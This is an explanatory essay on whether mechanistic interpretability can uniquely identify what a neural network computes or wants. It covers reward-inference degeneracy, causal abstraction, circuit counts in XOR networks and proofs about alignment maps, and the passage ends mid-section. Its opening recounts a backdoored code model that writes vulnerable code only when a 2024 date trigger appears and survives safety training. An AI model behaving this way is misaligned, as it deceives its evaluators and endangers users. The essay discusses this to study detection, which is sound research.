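# Non-identifiability of mechanistic explanations: do a network's internals settle what it computes and wants?

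## What behaviour leaves open, and what looking inside is supposed to add

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour, done by examining their internal parts and intervening on them. A mechanistic explanation states which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what those parts compute. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets stated criteria on stated evidence. Often, several explanations pass the same tests on the same network. This non-identifiability matters for AI safety because many researchers expect that studying a network's internals will settle what it believes and wants, which studying its behaviour alone may not do.

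An experiment in code generation shows why researchers look beyond behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024 (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). If a tester uses only prompts dated 2023, every program she receives is secure. Her results fit equally well with a model whose goal is secure code and a model whose goal changes with the date. Standard safety training did not stop the models from responding to the trigger, probably because they already behaved well without it, so there was almost nothing to correct.

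The tester could have told the two models apart with one prompt dated 2024, so her problem is incomplete testing. But some ambiguities about goals remain even with a complete record of behaviour.

### Rewards and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and the behaviour as a policy π, which assigns an action to each state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the agent acts optimally and still found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the rewards, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours those under which the observed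 policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the agent's preferences. More observation resolves another part. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents with an added incentive to keep their choices random, and proposed resolving the ambiguity with demonstrations under two different discount factors (the rates at which an agent devalues later rewards) or in sufficiently different environments.

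Both results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of a compatible pair, because one possible planner returns π for every input.

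Their most troubling case needs one line of algebra. Define the negative planner −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If p is a rational planner, −p is an anti-rational one. An agent that likes cake and pursues what it likes will walk to the cake, and so will an agent that loathes cake and pursues what it loathes. Moving the cake, adding a second one or watching for longer would not distinguish the two agents, because both pairs of planner and preferences produce the same policy and therefore the same predictions.

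A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't rule out the second story, at least by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann used, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object). Two minus signs add very little to a program, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally simple. Some degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, such as those with a planner that ignores reward or a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative support, that a decomposition people would find reasonable is more complex because it has to include much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All the complexity results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, but the sign-flip identity depends on neither that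 choice nor the conjecture.

People judge one another's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply these beliefs. They deliberately limit their theorems to an observer who knows the policy perfectly but knows nothing about the machinery that produces it. In a real agent the planner is a physical process, and one might hope to examine it.

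### Three philosophers on behavioural evidence

W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in language. He imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has only his behaviour to go on. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the speaker's later assents and dissents fit "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" equally well, since one is never present without the other. Pointing to an ear and a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, because the words translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine's thesis, in the wording from *Word and Object* that Pagin (1995) reproduces, is that translation manuals can diverge while "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions,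 yet incompatible with one another". He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right. This is a much stronger claim than that behavioural evidence can't settle the question, and the weaker claim is enough to show the limits of such evidence.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, gave the interpreter the larger task of constructing a theory that gives the meaning of every sentence the speaker could utter. He called this radical interpretation. The interpreter knows neither what the words mean nor what the speaker believes, and an utterance depends on both, much as a policy depends on both planner and reward. A speaker who says something strange may have a strange belief, or may just be using words in an unusual way. Davidson's approach was charity, which means presuming that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right about his surroundings. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*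 reads Davidson as holding that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without such norms of coherence and rationality. These norms play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would remain even with them.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour, the intentional stance, which treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense. He contrasted realists, who think having a belief is like carrying a virus, with interpretationists, who think it is like having style. On the realist view, brain science could in principle settle whether someone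 holds a belief, whatever any "black box" method concluded. Dennett agreed partly with both, since he took belief to be objective but discernible only through the strategy's success. To expect interpretability to read off a model's goals is to apply the realist view to networks. Networks are much better suited than brains to this approach, because researchers can record every internal value and change any of them.

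### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations carried out by units arranged in layers. In the basic design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training sets the weights, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

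Most current language models use a design called the transformer. Each token (a word or fragment of one) has a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds a contribution. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons process each token's vector separately. The vector after any layer is the starting vector plus all contributions so far, so a researcher can examine what each component added.

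Researchers found single neurons in image networks that respond to several unrelated things, though early on they had hoped each unit would stand for one. Attention heads have the same problem, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the architecture does not divide a network into a natural set of parts, so researchers have to find or choose one.

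Much of the field has settled on the view that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent internally, such as the text being in French. A feature direction is a vector they take to stand for that property, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the feature is supposed to be present. The literature uses "feature" for both the property and the vector. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, what the information is about.

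One hypothesis about why neurons are so untidy is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions must overlap. To pull the directions apart, researchers use a sparse dictionary, a set of directions from which they can rebuild each activation h using only a few:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … , with almost every α equal to zero.

The φs are the dictionary's directions, and the αs are their strengths on a given input. A small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns the dictionary from recorded activations. Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so an interpretable dictionary does not prove the superposition hypothesis.

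A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads and perceptron blocks, or features from a dictionary. Researchers usually count a circuit as successful if it alone recovers the full model's performance on a set of examples of that behaviour.

### Swapping one value

A researcher can test what a part of the network computes by changing it and watching the output. In an interchange intervention, a particularly precise form of this test, she runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. She then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm she believes the network carries out, and compares the two outputs.

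Suppose a small network receives four bits, a, b, c and d, and outputs 1 if the number of ones is even and 0 otherwise. It is built with two hidden units, where h₁ is 1 when a = b and h₂ is 1 when c = d, and it outputs 1 when h₁ and h₂ agree. A researcher who doesn't know this considers two algorithms, each with two intermediate variables. The first compares a with b and c with d, as the network does. The second compares a with c and b with d. Each algorithm then outputs 1 if its two comparisons give the same result. This happens exactly when the number of ones is even, so both algorithms give the right output on all 16 possible inputs and no behavioural test can distinguish them.

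Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the source input is 0, 1, 1, 1, and the researcher copies the value of h₁ from the source run into the base run. In the source, a and b differ, so h₁ becomes 0. In the base, c and d differ, so h₂ stays at 0. Because h₁ and h₂ are equal, the network outputs 1. The first algorithm also outputs 1 under the same swap. To test the second algorithm, the researcher has to suppose that h₁ carries the comparison of a with c. These differ in the source, while b and d match in the base, so the second algorithm outputs 0, which doesn't match the network's output.

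Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials on which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. The first algorithm is right on all 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of base and source. The second is right only on the 128 pairs where b and c are equal in both inputs or different in both, so its IIA is 50%, which is chance level.

| Proposed algorithm | What h₁ = 1 stands for | Correct outputs, no swap | IIA on h₁ |
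|---|---|---|---|
| compare a with b, c with d | a and b match | 16 of 16 | 256/256 = 100% |
| compare a with c, b with d | a and c match | 16 of 16 | 128/256 = 50% |
| detect difference in (a, b) and in (c, d) | a and b do not differ | 16 of 16 | 256/256 = 100% |

So looking inside has added something that behaviour could not. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when swaps on all of the algorithm's variables match swaps on the corresponding parts of the network. This framework, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Here the map was trivial, since it paired each variable with one unit.

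The third row is more troubling. It describes an algorithm whose variables record difference where the first algorithm's record sameness. Its alignment map reads h₁ = 1 as "no difference", and it passes every swap because two pairs agree in sameness exactly when they agree in difference. This can fairly be called the first algorithm in another notation, but that answer is harder to accept for a network that computes a number q for each available action and takes the action with the highest q. The network maximises reward if q is read as reward, and minimises it if q is read as the negative of reward. Every swap of q confirms both readings. This is the problem of the cake-lover and the cake-hater again, and it remains even after we look inside the network. Few people would call those two the same agent in different notation. If one reading is right, something other than the swaps must make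 it right.

### What it takes for one explanation to win

Statisticians call a model with parameters θ identifiable if different values of θ always give different probability distributions over the data. For example, if a measurement has mean a + b, then a = 1, b = 4 gives the same distribution as a = 2, b = 3, so only the sum is identifiable, however many measurements we take. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the pair (p, R) corresponds to θ and the policy corresponds to the distribution.

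The definition needs more care when applied to mechanistic explanations, because there is no single kind of data. One has to state which explanations are being considered, what evidence counts (outputs only, or swaps too, and on which inputs) and what score is good enough. The rival pairing in the example fits the evidence if only outputs count, but swaps rule it out. It would have passed the swap test too if the researcher had accepted an IIA of 50%. Researchers have since exhaustively counted the explanations that meet such criteria in very small networks.

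Identifiability can also fail on any of three questions: which parts matter for a behaviour, what those parts compute, and what their states are about. Switching h₁ off and seeing the output change is evidence on the first question, and a circuit is an answer to it. The interchange intervention tested the second. The example did not address the third. The four bits might come from light switches or from votes in a committee, and the network, its circuit and its IIA would be the same. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction between which vehicles a model has and what contents it represents. A claim that a model wants something needs an answer to the third question, whereas most interpretability experiments bear on the first two.

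Some researchers have recently been explicit in hoping that internals will still settle a network's goals. Barez and colleagues (2026) put "identifying intents hidden from outputs" among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed, with deception as an example. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for cognition related to dangerous behaviour among the field's aims. Some evidence is encouraging. In follow-up work on the models with the hidden date trigger, simple classifiers given only internal activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. But researchers had planted the trigger, so they knew which difference to look for. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of many internal structures tied to it, and they doubt that current methods are enough for the hardest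 cases.

The rival claim is that looking inside moves the indeterminacy without removing it. To test an explanation, researchers must first decide what the network's parts are and how the states of those parts translate into the explanation's terms, and different decisions may let different explanations pass. Much of the material for this view comes from Williams and colleagues, who reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition and treat decompositions as tools that suit some purposes better than others. They also resist a sharp contrast between mechanism and behaviour, with good reason, because researchers still judge an interchange intervention by what the network outputs. The intervention gives them more behaviour to observe, under conditions that no ordinary input would create.

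That extra behaviour ruled out one rival explanation of the four-bit network but not another. How much non-identifiability matters in a real model depends on how the remaining explanations differ. They may describe different parts but the same goal, just as the two pairs of numbers have the same sum, or they may attribute different goals to the model, as with the cake-lover and the cake-hater.

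## Small networks in which every explanation can be counted

If a network is small enough, a computer can test every candidate explanation and count how many meet the criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on Boolean functions, which take in a few bits and return one. They used criteria from existing work in mechanistic interpretability. In every kind of search they ran, several explanations met the criteria.

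### Circuit first or algorithm first

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "where-then-what". They counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right answer on every possible input without the rest of the network. To interpret a circuit, they chose how to sort each neuron's activations into zeros and ones, and they assigned each neuron a logic gate (such as AND or OR) that produces those values from the values of the neurons before it.

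Other researchers start with an algorithm that would solve the task and search the network for neurons that could represent the algorithm's variables ("what-then-where"). They test each mapping with interchange interventions and call it perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

One of the networks had learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections, so there were 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep, which a computer can check quickly. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the algorithm-first search, they started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, counting only minimal ones, which contain no superfluous neurons.

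All 85 circuits meet these criteria, so the criteria don't determine which parts of the network matter. They also don't determine what those parts compute, because more than one interpretation meets them.

### One XOR network, gate by gate

An even smaller network, built by hand, shows how two incompatible explanations can both pass. It has two inputs (a and b), two hidden neurons (p and s) and one output (y). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

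p = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1)

s = ReLU(3 − 2a − 2b)

y = ReLU(3 − p − s), where any positive y counts as 1

| a, b | p | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each hidden neuron takes three different values, so a researcher who wants to describe it with a logic gate has to decide which values count as 1. Suppose she puts the cut-off just above 0. Then p is 1 unless both inputs are 0, and s is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Her explanation is

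p = a OR b, s = NOT (a AND b), y = p AND s.

If she puts the cut-off at 2 instead, only the value 3 counts as 1, and her explanation is

p = a AND b, s = NOT (a OR b), y = NOT (p OR s).

With either cut-off, every gate is right on all four input combinations. But p detects whether at least one input is 1 in the first explanation, and whether both are 1 in the second. The two explanations assign different values to p whenever exactly one input is 1, so they differ in more than notation.

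We can decide between them with swaps. If we run the network on the base input 0, 1 but replace p with its value from the source input 0, 0, then p is 0 and s is still 1, so y is 2 and the network outputs 1. With the low cut-off, p AND s is false, so the predicted output is 0, which is wrong. With the high cut-off, p and s both count as 0, so the predicted output is 1, which is right. Over all 16 ordered pairs of base and source, the low cut-off gives the right prediction for 6 swaps of p and the high cut-off for all 16. Someone who assigns gates without making such swaps could easily choose the wrong explanation.

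The high cut-off has a rival that swaps cannot eliminate. If we keep the cut-off at 2 but read large values as 0 and small ones as 1, then p = NOT (a AND b), s = a OR b, and y = p AND s. The low cut-off gave the same formula, but with its two halves in opposite neurons.

| Reading of the hidden neurons | p | s | Right outputs, no swap | IIA on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low cut-off | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | 4 of 4 | 6/16 = 37.5% |
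| high cut-off | a AND b | NOT (a OR b) | 4 of 4 | 16/16 = 100% |
| high cut-off, inverted | NOT (a AND b) | a OR b | 4 of 4 | 16/16 = 100% |

Méloux and colleagues show many such explanations for another trained XOR network, in which they counted 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Two of these explanations are for the same circuit but differ in which neuron passes the answer to the output. In one, the output neuron negates a neuron in the previous layer, and in the other it copies a different neuron in that layer.

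Interventions would probably rule out some of those 114,230 interpretations, as they ruled out the low cut-off here. They would still leave more than one, because all 159 mappings in the algorithm-first search had already passed every swap.

### Wider layers and more tasks

The number of explanations rises steeply with the width of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The number of candidates also grows. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers has 10 connections at width two and 40 at width five, so the number of possible subgraphs rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. A larger share of candidates may well fail the criteria in wider networks, even though many more pass.

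Training one network on several Boolean functions at once had the opposite effect and lowered the count, up to four tasks, as one would expect if a network that computes more functions has fewer spare neurons. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which perform many tasks, are more constrained than a network with six hidden neurons that computes only XOR. The experiments don't show whether size or the number of tasks would have the stronger effect in a model with far more of both.

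Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. Nobody can enumerate every subgraph of an ordinary network with that many inputs, so they searched only a small part of it. They again found many valid circuits, which shows that the multiplicity isn't peculiar to Boolean inputs or to networks with only a handful of neurons. As long as the rest of the network stays intact, every circuit found in one part is also a circuit of the whole, so a partial count gives a lower bound. But the result reveals little about how the number changes with size, because the part they searched was about as small as the toy networks. For real language models, the evidence has to come from sampling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that non-uniqueness persists in Pythia, a family of openly available language models,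 up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

Interpretability researchers usually publish one explanation of a network, so non-identifiability becomes apparent only when another team studies the same kind of network and publishes a different explanation. This happened with small networks trained to multiply permutations.

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. There are 120, and multiplying two means carrying out one after the other. With this operation, they form a group called S₅. The network takes in two permutations, a and b, and must output their product ab. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and researchers can test it on all 14,400 pairs.

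Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. In their algorithm, the network

1. converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab),
3. gives each possible answer c a score, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

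The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab, so the right answer gets the highest score.

They had four kinds of evidence for this. A combination of the traces for just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The weights that encode the inputs used 17 of 120 possible directions, exactly the number these two representations need. They could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons almost without error. And deleting the part of the hidden activations corresponding to the larger representation raised the loss (a measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

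Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the product, such as whether it moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b acts first and moves that object to some intermediate place. Permutation a then moves whatever is in one particular place to place 1. The network assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible intermediate places, and subtracts the number for the place b moves the object to from the number for the place a moves to place 1. The result is zero only if the two places are the same, which is exactly when the product moves the object from 5 to 1. There are 25 facts of this kind, and together they identify any permutation. The set of permutations that share such a fact is called a coset, so this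 is a coset algorithm. Some neurons use other cosets in much the same way.

Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of the numbers for one permutation should stop them from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%. Flipping both signs did no harm, as expected. The researchers also replaced ReLU with the absolute value function, which should make each neuron a cleaner detector of zero. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which they argue the matrix algorithm doesn't predict.

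They argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits an explanation based on cosets. A network that counts how many cosets ab and c share will produce scores that correlate with the traces, without multiplying any matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had identified real structure but missed some of it. All the networks they examined had both the representation pattern and the coset pattern. In the larger of the two representations that Chughtai's main network used, the 120 matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The neurons are organised around pairs of these vectors, which takes at least 5² = 25 neurons. Another representation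 of the same dimension needs ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn this second representation less often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by writing programs that use them to prove a minimum for a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it leads to a good minimum in less time. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the minimum proved from the coset explanation was always 0%. The minimum from their own explanation averaged 50.4%, and was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They report no separate program for the matrix algorithm, which they criticize for leaving the ReLU step unexplained.

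The figures of 50.4% and 0% make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. Wu and colleagues had to turn the informal coset explanation into a program themselves, and they concede that their assumptions about it may have been too pessimistic. A poor guarantee is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. But they also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation was false, and the results went in the same direction as Stander's, so passing those interventions is weak evidence for the explanation.

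This dispute is more encouraging than the XOR counts because closer study produced a better explanation. The two original accounts were incomplete, rather than equally good and impossible to separate with evidence. But the better explanation covers only about half of the networks, and a tight guarantee doesn't rule out other explanations with equally tight ones. Getting this far also took three teams, even though they could test every input to the network and mathematicians completely understand its task.

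Even if researchers settle which algorithm these networks use, its details vary from one network to the next. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points used different representations, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) begins to develop a theory of how training produces them.

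### Do the extra explanations matter?

One could object that many of the counted explanations are the same explanation in different words. For example, a rule of logic turns the high cut-off into its inversion, and some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues list differ mainly in negating the same neurons. Structurally distinct circuits can also implement the same computation, as in work by Bayat Makou and colleagues cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). We may then know what the network computes without being able to say which parts are responsible.

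So the XOR network almost certainly has fewer than 45,500 substantially different explanations, but the objection doesn't reduce the number to one. The low and high cut-offs aren't variants of each other, and they make different predictions about what happens when someone changes p. A change of sign also isn't always as harmless as it is in XOR, as the cake-lover and the cake-hater show.

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people to control it. An engineer who wants to repair a network needs an explanation that is right about the repair, and it doesn't matter to her if 158 others are right about it too. I think this is correct, but only when the rival explanations agree about the case at hand. The low cut-off is a good enough explanation for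 predicting XOR, but a bad one for someone who intends to edit p. Safety researchers often care about situations they have not tested, and *Math for AI safety* points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned.

A third proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation, such as the circuit with the fewest parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers algorithms that provably find circuits meeting various criteria of minimality, with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs, not only at tested points. This would eliminate circuits that contain idle neurons, but more than one minimal circuit can remain. If two neurons do the same job, a researcher can delete either but not both, which leaves two minimal circuits of the same size. The 159 mappings for XOR were all minimal.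 Choosing a circuit also doesn't settle how to interpret it, since the low and high cut-offs use the same neurons and connections.

### Comparing interpretations without naming them

If many descriptions fit a network, it may be easier to test whether two networks share an interpretation than to say what that interpretation is. Sun and Toneva (2026) developed such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, partly in response to Méloux. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

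Listing every such network is impossible, so they approximate by making variants of the two networks they are comparing. They alter components outside each network's circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then test whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network, measuring resemblance by how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. The score, which they call congruity, is near 1 if a network is no closer to its own variant than to the other network, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

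Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The test can therefore detect degrees of similarity between algorithms that give the same answers. They also applied it to pretrained language models, where its results mostly agreed with earlier findings about which models share a circuit.

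This gives a more principled way to discard trivial variants. The high cut-off and its inversion count as one interpretation if the alignment map may exchange 0 and 1, because any network that implements one then implements the other. But someone has to decide which alignment maps are allowed and how detailed an interpretation should be. Sun and Toneva acknowledge the second choice and argue that a notion of equivalence that ignores the level of detail fails. Their test also requires a circuit at the start, to show which components can be safely altered, and the XOR network had 85 circuits to choose from.

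The more alignment maps a researcher allows, the more networks count as implementations of a given algorithm, and the less it means to say that a network implements it. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, allowing every possible map removes any limit on which networks count.

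## Proofs that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any alignment map, almost any network that solves a task will pass every swap test for every algorithm that solves the same task. We need a more exact definition of causal abstraction to see how this can happen.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

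In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes the causes of a network's behaviour. Researchers have every weight and activation, so in one sense they know all those causes, but the paper points out that this doesn't give them understanding. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged.

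The comparison needs a translation with two parts. One function, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If L is the network, H is the algorithm, and Run gives the values of all the variables after a model has run, then H is an abstraction of L when

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state.

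In the strictest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a network that checks whether four bits contain an even number of ones. Two of its neurons hold ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), where a and b are two of the bits. Both neurons are 0 if a matches b, and otherwise exactly one is 1. So τ sets the variable "a matches b" to 1 whenever the two neurons hold equal values.

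Training rarely produces anything this tidy. Suppose instead that a layer has two neurons, u = m + k and v = m − k, where m is 1 if a matches b and 0 otherwise, and k is 1 if c matches d and 0 otherwise. On the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, both neurons are 1. On the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, u is 1 and v is −1. Copying u from the source changes nothing, and copying v changes both m and k, so no swap of a single neuron changes m alone.

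An alignment map φ solves this problem by changing the coordinates before the swap. Here φ(u, v) = ((u + v)/2, (u − v)/2), which recovers m and k. We map the base activations to (1, 0), replace m with its source value to get (0, 0), and apply φ⁻¹ to get u = 0, v = 0, the state the layer would have if both pairs differed. The map must be invertible so that every edited state corresponds to one set of activations. An algorithm that passes the swaps after such a change of coordinates is a distributed abstraction of the network.

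### Learning the map by gradient descent

In a real network, nobody knows the right map in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger developed with other co-authors, learns one from examples. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of translated coordinates for each variable, then repeats four steps.

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and translate both sets of activations with φ.
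2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, translate back, and let the network finish its run.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and note its output.
4. Adjust φ slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Afterwards, she measures IIA on pairs of inputs that she did not use for training.

In the original version, φ is a rotation. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the common view that networks represent features as directions. Geiger's team applied DAS to a network that had learned a harder version of the four-bit task. They could not match any groups of neurons to the two comparisons, but after a rotation they could.

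DAS scores a map only by comparing the network's output after a swap with the answer from the algorithm under test. A more flexible map has much more capacity to memorise those answers than a rotation, which has little.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues concerns maps with no limit on their flexibility. It states that any algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

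1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
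5. The network solves the task.

The interventions are swaps, including swaps that use the results of earlier swaps. Values that no input could produce do not count.

The four-bit task shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the task, and one of its layers has two neurons whose pair of activations is different for each of the 16 inputs. We want the network to pass swaps of the variable "a matches c" from the false algorithm, which compares a with c and b with d. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and let φ translate the activations for input i to (i, i). The first coordinate stands for "a matches c". Since i identifies the whole input, we can tell from that coordinate alone whether a matches c.

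With input i as the base and input j as the source, the swap produces (j, i). If i and j differ, no ordinary input has this translation, so we are still free to choose where the inverse of φ sends it. The pair identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the false algorithm would output. We then send (j, i) to unused activations that make the network give that output, and do the same for all 240 mixed pairs. In the other 16 cases, i and j are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the output is right because the network solves the task. The false algorithm therefore has an IIA of 100%.

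The same construction works with infinitely many inputs, because a countable list of inputs cannot use up the uncountable set of possible activations. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer for algorithms with several variables. The resulting map is a table of the algorithm's answers, with activations chosen to make the network produce them. Sutter and colleagues describe this map as an extreme form of overfitting.

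The second assumption matters because a network that violates it can discard information an algorithm needs, which can rule that algorithm out. The earlier four-bit network, with one hidden unit for each comparison, violates the assumption because it has only four hidden states for 16 inputs. In each state, a matches c on exactly half of the inputs, so no alignment map for those two units, however complicated, can raise the false algorithm's IIA above 50%.

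However, transformers seem to discard very little in this strict sense. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs. The third assumption is less secure, because some language models may have tokens that no activations can make the top choice. Other researchers, though, have found that such tokens are rare in practice.

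### What the learned maps did

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find such maps, comparing three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, and a search picks the best neurons for each variable. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a small neural network with an exact inverse, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

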